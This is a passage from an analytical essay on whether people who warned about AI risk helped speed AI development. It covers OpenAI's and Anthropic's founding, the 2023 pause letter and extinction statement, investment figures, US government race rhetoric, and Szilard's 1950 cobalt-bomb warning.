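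Musk was describing a private conversation more than a decade old, in a lawsuit that depended on OpenAI having had a charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that safety had not been Musk's priority and that he had called employees who worked on it jackasses. The trial did not settle the question, as the jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman*, 2026).

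The older emails confirm that Musk was afraid of Google. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought the chance of DeepMind creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. The same reasoning had led American analysts to believe in a missile gap with the Soviet Union.

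In these emails, Musk mainly feared that one company might control AGI. When a reporter asked about his views in April 2016, he wrote that nobody should hold such power alone, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI." Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other OpenAI founders, wrote to Musk in September 2017 that the laboratory's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Hassabis might create one, but told Musk that the structure he was demanding would let him become a dictator himself.

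Bostrom and Yudkowsky had warned mainly about a machine that nobody could control. Building your own AGI is a more tempting response to a different danger, that of an AGI in the hands of the wrong person. If the machine will disobey its maker, adding a second maker does not obviously help. A correspondent raised a related objection with Musk in January 2016, warning that OpenAI's plan to publish its research might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

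### Paying for a rival to Google

The rivalry pushed up salaries. On the day of OpenAI's launch, 11 December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind planned to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. He proposed raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and the founding team's salaries went from $175,000 to $275,000. Musk had insisted on announcing $1 billion in commitments, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever others did not provide, and eventually gave about $38 million.

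That bought little computing power by Google's standards. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the graphics chips used to train AI systems, and estimated that one division of Google had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, and thought somebody could eventually build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. By January 2018 Musk considered OpenAI "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He left the board the next month. That December he wrote, in an email listed in The Tech Emails Files, that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis".

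OpenAI created a for-profit company in March 2019. Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* (2026) reports that Savitt argued the company was critical to buying computing power and paying top scientists, so that OpenAI could compete with DeepMind. Altman testified in May 2026 that creating it was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). In January 2023 Microsoft invested $10 billion, more than 250 times what Musk had given.

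People who feared Google, and in some cases AGI itself, founded OpenAI. Microsoft funded most of its growth for ordinary business reasons. In 2016 Microsoft had offered OpenAI cheap computing in return for promoting its cloud services. Musk said this condition made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped it. The warnings about AI contributed to OpenAI's founding, but only indirectly to its later size.

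### Anthropic and the later start-ups

Dario Amodei, who became one of the most important people at OpenAI, had already met Tallinn through Yudkowsky's institute. According to Semafor's unnamed sources, Amodei pushed forward the large language models behind ChatGPT, then left with colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021, partly because they did not think OpenAI was focused enough on safety. He has since explained the departure less critically, saying that it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision and that he preferred to pursue his own with people he trusted.

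Anthropic describes its strategy as a calculated bet that, although AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front than to leave the lead to others. Altman made a similar argument to Musk in 2015, but in Anthropic's version OpenAI is one of the companies that a more careful developer needed to match.

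Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", because a new competitor might speed everyone up. He has said that he discussed it with Yudkowsky around that time. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gave heavily to related causes, also invested. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime participant in the same debates, turned down the chance to invest, partly because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans.

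Tallinn thinks Anthropic would have existed without these investors. He argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that Amodei and his colleagues could have gone to ordinary venture capitalists but did not want the profit motive to play a large part at the start. Other companies founded by people from OpenAI did raise money from venture capitalists. If Tallinn is right, his money affected who had a say in Anthropic more than whether it existed. He did not take a board seat this time, but pressed for a safety researcher he trusted to have one.

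Tallinn's explanation does not apply to Anthropic's founders, who were much harder to replace than his money. They had spent years building OpenAI's most capable models before they left. If they left because of concern about safety, that concern led to the creation of a second leading laboratory.

Two later start-ups followed the same pattern. In 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI research, and four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI. He testified in 2026 that the way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it from people who wanted to make money on it, and then acknowledged that xAI is for-profit. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which says it will build nothing else until it has built a safe superintelligence.

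### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had got Altman and many others interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the goal seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

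There are reasons to doubt Altman's message, although it looks like a confession from someone exceptionally well placed to know. Yudkowsky had been accusing people like Altman of endangering everyone, and *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that Altman was trolling him. It also suited Altman to share the responsibility with a critic. He wrote the message seven years after OpenAI's launch, when the company had just become famous.

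Mallaby's account confirms Altman's claim about DeepMind's funding. Altman also ought to know who interested him in AGI, although he says "many of us" without naming the others. His claim that Yudkowsky was "critical" in the decision to start OpenAI has less support. In their 2015 emails, Altman and Musk name Google as the reason to act and mention neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom. Yudkowsky may still have shaped how they thought about Google, since people seldom mention in an email the author who first made them worry, but "critical" is a strong word for that kind of influence.

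Yudkowsky did not want this result. He has recalled crying alone late at night after OpenAI's creation and thinking, "so this is what humanity will elect to do". He has also written that its launch destroyed an emerging spirit of cooperation among the people working towards AGI. His view that founding OpenAI was a mistake is compatible with Altman's view that Yudkowsky's own writing helped to cause it.

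### How much sooner?

The main technical advances behind today's AI came from people who were not trying to prevent a catastrophe. In 2012 Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on GPUs. Their success persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. For years afterwards, Hinton and other leading deep learning researchers dismissed or played down the idea that AI might wipe people out. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that large language models depend on.

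Google would have been a formidable AI company even without DeepMind. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, while the most active universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. He thought the basic algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that computing power, data and infrastructure drove progress. Sutskever had written much the same six months earlier. If they were right, cheaper chips would have brought much of the progress regardless of who founded which company.

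OpenAI's founders did not foresee how they would succeed. Sutskever wrote in 2016 that they were "doing pretty badly with language". In January 2018 Brockman still described their credible path to AGI as having AI systems compete against each other, as in the video game Dota. The language models they succeeded with came later and relied on Google's transformer.

But OpenAI then trained larger and larger language models, which Google had the means to do but had not done, betting that size alone would bring new abilities. It published GPT-3 in May 2020. According to the second review of Mallaby's book, DeepMind underestimated the value of scale in about 2019 and fell behind for a while. DeepMind did not describe a language model of similar ambition, Gopher, until December 2021. Amodei, who was at OpenAI largely because he cared about safety, was among those who pushed hardest for scale.

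This is the best evidence that people worried about AI risk made AI arrive sooner. GPT-3 probably sped DeepMind up by more than the nineteen months between GPT-3 and Gopher, because DeepMind had the advantage of seeing that GPT-3 worked. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI had released an idea hazard. On the other hand, if OpenAI hadn't made the bet, a different group might have made it in 2021, when the chips were cheaper.

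OpenAI, founded partly because its founders feared DeepMind, also helped DeepMind by publishing its research. In July 2017, Sutskever proudly reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles. Karpathy later warned Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept publishing, it "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could immediately copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale.

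Altman later proposed discouraging some competitors by releasing a capable model sooner. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, disclosed in the trial and quoted by Willison, he suggested releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wrote that OpenAI should do it before another company did, because this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". It is unclear from the email as quoted whether he wanted fewer rivals because he feared what they would do with AGI or because he wanted their customers.

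Torres makes the boldest claim about acceleration but gives no figure in years. Altman gave none when he credited Yudkowsky, and neither does Tallinn, who thinks AI would have arrived nearly as fast without his own investments. The dates allow only a rough guess. Thiel's early money may have let DeepMind start two or three years sooner, but a small company starting two years earlier does not bring AGI two years closer when progress depends on better chips. OpenAI's bet on scale probably advanced large language models by one to several years. These amounts cannot simply be added together, because part of OpenAI's effect was to make up for DeepMind's slowness in one area.

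Torres's stronger suggestion, that there would be no race at all, is hard to believe. Google, Facebook and Microsoft were already spending heavily on AI for commercial reasons, and the transformer paper would still have been published. The companies might have kept selling translation and advertising for longer without anyone announcing a plan to build a superhuman machine. The worried founders seem to have made that plan respectable earlier than it would otherwise have been, and recruited some of the best researchers to it.

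### Are careful builders better than the alternative?

The founders' usual defence is that someone was going to build AGI anyway. They argue that a company worried about the danger can do safety research on the most capable models, show competitors that precautions are practical and advise governments from experience. If it stays out, they say, people who care less about the danger will build the same models a little later. Brockman qualified this defence in 2018, when he wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and promised that OpenAI would not risk destroying the world in "a down-to-the-wire race".

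Anthropic has sometimes acted in line with this defence. Tallinn says the company could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited to address safety concerns. He calls the company far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he has seen, and credits it with new methods for constraining what a model does. People who might otherwise have criticised from outside now work there on such methods. Carlsmith spent years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the research on AI risk, then announced that he was leaving to help design Claude's character.

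Anthropic's decision to delay Claude did not keep chatbots from the public, however. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. This shows that a careful company can pass up an advantage, but that its restraint may cause little delay when a competitor is ready to release its own product. To influence its competitors, the company has to keep up with them, which requires better models and a great deal of investors' money.

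Critics reply that AI companies gradually come to base all their other decisions on the need to keep up. OpenAI began as a non-profit with no obligations to investors, but within four years its leaders had concluded that they needed a for-profit company to stay competitive. Brockman had called "the moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool and said that to keep it they had to try their best to remain a non-profit. A company whose investors expect enormous returns will also find it hard to stop its work, or to welcome a law that would stop it. Tallinn complained to Semafor about leaders who were privately concerned but publicly tried "to avoid any steps that would address the issue".

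The defence also has a weakness that appears only when several people use it. Altman thought the world needed a more careful builder than Google, and the founders of Anthropic thought it needed a more careful one than OpenAI. Musk, who had helped to start OpenAI, concluded that the world needed xAI. At most one company can be the most careful, but every attempt to be that company adds a competitor, and each new competitor gives the next founder another reason to believe that AGI is coming anyway. Altman's premise in 2015 that nobody could stop AI was a judgement about what other people would do, and he made it more likely to be true by acting on it.

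A defender can accept all this and still support Anthropic, since by 2021 Google and OpenAI would both have carried on without it. The case for one more careful company gets stronger as the number of competitors grows, because each newcomer adds proportionally less to the race. For the same reason, the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI bear more responsibility. Hardly anyone was trying to build AGI in 2010. In 2015, the rich and famous people behind OpenAI could have first used their money and reputations to promote the letter calling for regulation that Altman decided to hold back. They did not try this, though it might have failed.

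Torres compares the founders who worried about AI risk to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain. The comparison is unfair to those who joined once the danger existed, and it is based on the assumption that the founders created the danger, when Google had ample means to create it without them. But the founders' defence does have the gap that the comparison suggests. When they say that the alternative would be worse, they are usually comparing their company with a less careful rival, and seldom with a world in which fewer people had tried to build the technology.

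Tallinn has tried to steer AI by funding the companies that build it for longer than almost anyone. He told Semafor that this strategy had failed, and that governments should limit the computing power anyone may use to train a new model. He also said he was "not sure if anyone should be" doing Anthropic's work on dangerous systems. But he still says he cannot see that the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest in the company.

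## Public alarm about AI since 2023, investors and governments

The early warnings about AGI reached a small circle, some of whose members went on to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 2023 ChatGPT had made AI famous, so people who were worried about it began to address voters, journalists and ministers. These later warnings could not have led to the companies' founding, but they might still have brought the companies more money or persuaded governments to want what they were building.

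### The pause letter and the extinction statement

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The letter called on governments to impose the pause if the companies did not quickly agree to one, and asked the laboratories to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts could audit. It eventually collected 31,810 signatures.

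Elon Musk was one of the signatories. That June, a month before he announced xAI, he told a conference in France that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but wanted to say it for the record (Fortune, 2023).

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of three leading AI laboratories. These three were warning the public about technology their own laboratories were building, but the statement did not commit them to doing anything about the risk.

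No laboratory paused. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the March letter, wrote a year later in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up, and he blamed their commitment to speed and competitive advantage (Aguirre, 2024). Gizmodo (2023) called the pause "more like a firing gun" and pointed to Amazon's announcement that September of an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic. This shows that the letter failed to stop the race, but not that it started or accelerated it. Microsoft had already put $10 billion into OpenAI two months before the letter appeared.

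### What happened to spending

If the warnings drew in money, total spending might have risen after the spring of 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds up corporate investment in AI, including mergers and public share offerings. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the capital spending of the companies that run the largest data centres. In billions of dollars:

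| Year | Corporate investment in AI | Capital spending by the largest data-centre companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 361 | 131 |
| 2022 | 253 | 159 |
| 2023 | 201 | 154 |
| 2024 | 253 | 241 |
| 2025 | 582 | 416 |

In the year of the two warnings, corporate investment fell by a fifth and data-centre spending fell slightly, but both then rose steeply. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, projects that data-centre companies' capital spending will reach about $770 billion in 2026.

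The dip in spending in 2023 is weaker evidence than it seems that the warnings did not increase investment. A very large data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the money that executives committed in 2023, for whatever reason, would have appeared in the accounts later.

Sales of AI chips respond faster. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, compared with about 2.5-fold a year since then. The surge came in the same year as the warnings, but Epoch AI links it to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had both come out before the letter. John Dinsdale, an analyst quoted by CIO Dive, likewise dates the boom in data-centre spending to the launch of ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

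The computing power that companies use to train their largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The growth rate may have changed slightly in 2023, but a large change would probably be visible in the six-year trend. Companies were already scaling up rapidly when almost nobody outside the field was alarmed.

### Fear as advertising

As soon as the pause letter appeared, some critics accused its signatories of exaggerating what language models could do, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus later took this complaint further in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, an essay from early March 2026, arguing that the people who most wanted to slow AI had sped it up. He says that by insisting language models would soon change the world, they gave the companies "essentially free publicity" and helped to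 make them very rich.

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, compares AI executives with the tobacco companies. Tobacco companies fought regulation by asking for more research. He thinks AI executives fight it by talking about the end of civilisation, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only AI's makers can control it. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up, and within months she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

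*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), also from AlgorithmWatch, explains why this kind of talk costs a company so little. If AI stays under control, the company's profits are safe, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to care about profits. But a rule against deepfakes could cost the company money next year.

Kayser-Bril concedes that the executives probably did not plan this together and more likely noticed that the story worked. His evidence that the story had an effect is mainly the order of events. The European Parliament still passed the AI Act, and he does not show that a stricter version would have made anyone train models more slowly. If he is right, the warnings protected the companies from some rules, which speeds up AI less directly than bringing in investors does.

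The claim about investors also has a gap. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), the imminent arrival of AGI is central to companies' pitch for investment. An investor who believes the promise that a machine will soon do most human work expects an enormous profit, but a warning that the machine may kill everyone ought to make the shares less attractive. The warning could still help by making the promise more believable, since a seller who admits that a product is dangerous seems unlikely to be inventing its power. This is plausible, but neither Marcus nor AlgorithmWatch names an investor who reasoned this way.

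Leopold Aschenbrenner is the closest example. He had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AGI was coming fast and that the United States must not fall behind. At about the same time, he launched a hedge fund of the same name. The fund grew to more than $1.5 billion, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025). Many safety researchers felt that he had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch.

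His investors read the essay, some of them before they paid. But he also told them that early believers could make perhaps a hundred times their money, which gave them a reason to invest unrelated to preventing a disaster. The fund also bet on listed companies, such as chipmakers and power suppliers. When a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the previous shareholders, and the company gains only indirectly from a higher share price. The $1.5 billion was also small compared with the $582 billion of corporate investment in AI that year. The fund grew much larger in 2026, then nearly collapsed that July, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*.

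Most investors could react to the products themselves. Anyone who had watched colleagues use ChatGPT all day could see a market without reading a statement about extinction. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025. The leading companies' revenue was growing at historically fast rates, though their computing costs were growing too.

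Marcus would answer that the market rested on exaggeration. In a draft from summer 2025, he listed language models' failings, including miscounting letters and making illegal chess moves. He saw no evidence that they could outcompete human scientists at anything except menial work, and found it laughable that anyone expected these problems to disappear within three years. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in September 2026. Marcus was wrong about how soon the models could do serious science.

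His claim that warnings accelerated AI could still be true, because a true warning can attract money as easily as an exaggerated one. But it is harder to support. If the models had been as poor as he thought, the warnings would have been an obvious explanation for the hundreds of billions of dollars invested. Since the models kept improving, investors would have had good reason to pay for them even if they had never heard a warning.

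### The race for AGI

Governments may be easier to influence this way than investors. A minister told that AGI could decide who rules the world might want it even if it never makes a profit, and more so if a rival could get it first. Casey Mock, whose essay prompted Marcus to publish his own, compares Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, to a six-year-old who has seen only McDonald's commercials and is then driven past a McDonald's. In extracts published in New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026), Mock writes that people worried about AI spent years telling Washington that whoever controlled it would control the future, without considering who might be listening.

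In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations that year, according to MeriTalk. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed it, told Axios (2025) that everyone was heading towards AGI and that the United States had to get there first. When the reporter asked about the danger of people losing control of it, he replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese, and that there were risks to confront along the way.

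Kuiken had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress might surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover it. American scientists had made a similar assumption about germ warfare in 1942. Under either assumption, there was little need for evidence about the rival. Critics pointed out that the commission's nearly 800-page report offered no evidence that China was racing to build AGI, and they compared the proposal to the missile gap.

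Kuiken had clearly heard of the danger by the time of the interview, but he treated it as a problem to solve on the way to AGI. He acted out of fear of China, and any account of AGI as a powerful technology, including the companies' own, could have given him that motive. People worried about extinction did help spread the idea that AGI would be powerful enough to matter. But the commission could only make a recommendation, so even if their warnings had inspired it, this would not show that they had made AGI arrive sooner.

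Aschenbrenner's essay may have had more influence on officials than the commission did. He warned of a Chinese lead as well as of AI itself, and he wanted officials to act. Goldman reports that national security officials passed the essay around. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Goldman that he could imagine a general reading it and saying, "This requires action." Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes Aschenbrenner's prediction that AGI would give its owner "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage", and describes such fears as widespread among people who think about defence professionally.

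The commission published its recommendation five months after the essay, but Kuiken did not mention the essay to Axios. An AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had mostly written up what people in the leading laboratories already believed. Officials who met those people could have learned the same ideas from them without reading the 165-page essay. The essay probably helped spread the idea of a race through Washington, but Goldman names no programme that the government started or enlarged because of it.

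In September 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a similar reason for refusing to slow down. "We can't pause", he said, because China would not, and if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". Fear of a rival had made a warning ineffective, but the warning had not accelerated development, since the government was only continuing at its existing pace.

The United States and China do not appear to be in a close race in private AI investment. Stanford HAI counts $286 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12 billion in China. These figures exclude Chinese state investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

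### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Marcus's main example of a government that coveted AI is the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic refused to give the American military unrestricted access to its models, citing mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. According to *Let's Be Evil* (Hanna, Muldowney and Bender, 2026), President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Hegseth called the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI announced it would make a deal with the Pentagon instead. Marcus suggests that Hegseth may have been so aggressive partly because people worried about AI had helped convince the White House that the nation's survival depended on language models.

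Marcus is right to say "perhaps". *Tech-authoritarian gaslighting*, by exasperatedalien, recounts that the Pentagon had signed a $200 million contract for access to Claude the previous July, so it wanted the technology and had it well before the quarrel. The two sides were arguing about who would decide how the military used it. A defence secretary can want software for surveillance or drones without believing that it is about to become superhuman. And if the administration had thought that the nation's survival depended on Claude, telling every federal agency to stop using it would have been odd, although OpenAI could supply a replacement.

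Neither Marcus nor Mock quotes Hegseth, or anyone who worked for him, on what people had told him about AGI, so it is uncertain whether he had heard the warnings, let alone acted on them. The dispute is also weak evidence that anyone was building AI faster, because the military changed its supplier, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both already building the most capable models they could.

### Worse to be right

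A third claim concerns people who took the danger seriously and went to work on it. Dylan Matthews, who covered a 2015 effective altruism conference as a journalist, wrote in 2026 that he had been wrong to dismiss the concern about AI he met there. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many had concluded that AI was among the world's most important problems. henryaj replies in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that they were right, but that being right led some of them to help build what they feared.

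His best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent the method to make AI do what people want. It also turned language models, which had only continued whatever text a user typed, into helpful assistants that companies could sell.

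The essay's other example is the discovery that language models improve predictably as developers make them larger. This let a company estimate how good a model would be before training it, which made spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training less risky. henryaj cites the journalist Karen Hao's account of a dispute at OpenAI over a new Microsoft supercomputer with ten thousand chips. Amodei wanted to use all of them for the next language model, while many of his colleagues doubted that this would work or preferred to increase the size gradually.

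These events took place before 2023, among people who had read the warnings years earlier, so the public letters cannot have caused them. But these events may explain more of the boom than the letters do. If ChatGPT set off the surge in spending, as Epoch AI and Dinsdale believe, then the people who worked out how to make a chatbot helpful had a large part in it. They already knew about the danger, and at least their work on human feedback was a response to it.

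It is less certain whether they made AI arrive sooner, and henryaj admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Any company that wanted to sell a chatbot would have needed to stop it rambling, and would have had money to spend on finding a way. If that had taken two more years, the boom might have started around 2025. Effective altruists can also point to the organisations they set up during that time to test dangerous models, and to their work staffing government safety institutes. Those institutions might do more good than two extra years would have, but only if they work.

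### Pressure to slow down

The warnings also led some people to try to restrain AI. In the year after the pause letter, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain. Aguirre lists these among the results of growing public alarm. He also mentions the EU's AI Act, but the EU was already negotiating it when the letter appeared, so the warnings were at most partly responsible for it.

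Much of this restraint was voluntary and did not last. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). By then the American government had begun to intervene more directly. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar abilities. These measures delayed users' access to finished models but did not necessarily slow work on the next ones.

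That month more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter to the American government. They wrote that the world lacked the tools to "deliberately pace" progress across all the leading companies, and asked the government to support an international effort to develop them. This was a smaller request than the 2023 call for a pause.

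In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people viewed his post, compared with 6.1 million for a similar message from a departing OpenAI researcher in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) suggests that the public was more willing to listen because it had already turned against data centres. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 of them, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year.

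Cancelled data centres are the largest restraint on AI in dollars, and warnings about extinction probably did little to cause the cancellations. In one survey, 77% of respondents worried that data centres would raise their electricity bills. Cancellations that follow a warning don't prove that the warning caused them, just as a surge in spending after a warning doesn't.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest by introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that it would criminalise AI already in use. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

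Dario Amodei opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This delay would counter the acceleration he expects from AI doing its own research.

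At the end of November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web, they suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days that companies could easily game this measure, and that it would miss much of what makes a model capable. A limit based on a poor measure could even lead companies to make their models more powerful in ways the measure misses.

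David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", when an industry shapes its own rules for its own benefit, according to *AI leaders beg*, a December report by Axios. Large companies can afford assessors and lawyers more easily than a start-up can, and a rule that slows everybody protects whoever is ahead. Altman had once suggested releasing a model partly to make it harder for new competitors to raise money. But Amodei's plan would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training, which would be a large sacrifice to make for keeping out smaller rivals.

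Sacks accuses the companies of talking about catastrophe to get regulation, while Kayser-Bril accuses them of doing it to avoid regulation. Both could be partly right if the companies want rules for future superintelligence but as few as possible for the products they sell now. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted in September that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Audits would restrict companies much less than a limit on how capable a model may become, and a state could require audits without waiting for China to agree.

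## Warnings that were not followed by a race

Companies were already spending heavily on AI when the public warnings of 2023 appeared, so it is hard to tell what the warnings changed. Scientists have also publicised dangers that, as far as anyone knows, nobody then hurried to create. In 1950 Leo Szilard described a bomb that could kill everyone on Earth. In 1974 American biologists called for a pause in some genetic engineering, and in 2024 an international group warned against making bacteria out of mirror-image molecules. These cases were chosen because no race followed, so they cannot show how often warnings are harmless, but comparing them with the races can suggest what conditions were missing.

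### A bomb to kill everyone

On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, which scientists thought might be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. Less than four weeks later, NBC broadcast *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950), a discussion among Szilard, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, and the chemist Harrison Brown. Szilard had wanted the broadcast because Truman had not explained what hydrogen bombs would mean and the newspapers had printed false statements along with true ones.

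Szilard first estimated that defending the country would soon cost about $40 billion a year, including $15 billion to move people out of the coastal cities. He then warned that a country could deliberately design its hydrogen bombs to produce long-lasting radioactive dust, which would gradually settle over the whole planet and kill everybody. He did not name a material on the air, but he gave cobalt as an example in a note to the transcript that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed that April. People came to call the imagined weapon the cobalt bomb.

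Szilard argued that a country losing a war might threaten to kill everybody on Earth, and that it would be "invincible" if the enemy did not dare to test the threat. He wanted Americans to understand where Truman's decision could lead, and was not proposing that anyone build the bomb.

Bethe had been more reluctant to speak. He told listeners that he had opposed any public discussion before Truman's decision, because it would show the Russians that Americans thought the hydrogen bomb was feasible and were making it. "This, more or less, forces them to do the same", he said. Once Truman had announced the project, Bethe thought silence would no longer conceal much from the Russians. He also feared that the armed forces would soon base their plans on the new bomb, as they had with the atomic bomb, and that debate would then come too late.

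Three days after the broadcast, David Lilienthal, who had just retired as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, called the speakers "oracles of annihilation" and complained that their suggestions contained "ideas the Russians may not yet have thought of". Szilard replied in a newspaper that Lilienthal had called the statements frightening but not untrue. If a house was on fire, Szilard wrote, he was against keeping it secret for fear of scaring the occupants. He added that scientists had discussed the hydrogen bomb privately since October 1949 and, with one exception, had said nothing in public until Truman decided. Szilard had once campaigned for silence about uranium, but he now thought that the scientists' silence about the hydrogen bomb "might have been a mistake".

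Two weeks before Szilard spoke, Einstein had already said publicly that a successful hydrogen bomb would make it technically possible to poison the atmosphere and end all life. But Szilard added that a country could do this on purpose and gain from threatening to do so, so Lilienthal's complaint had some merit.

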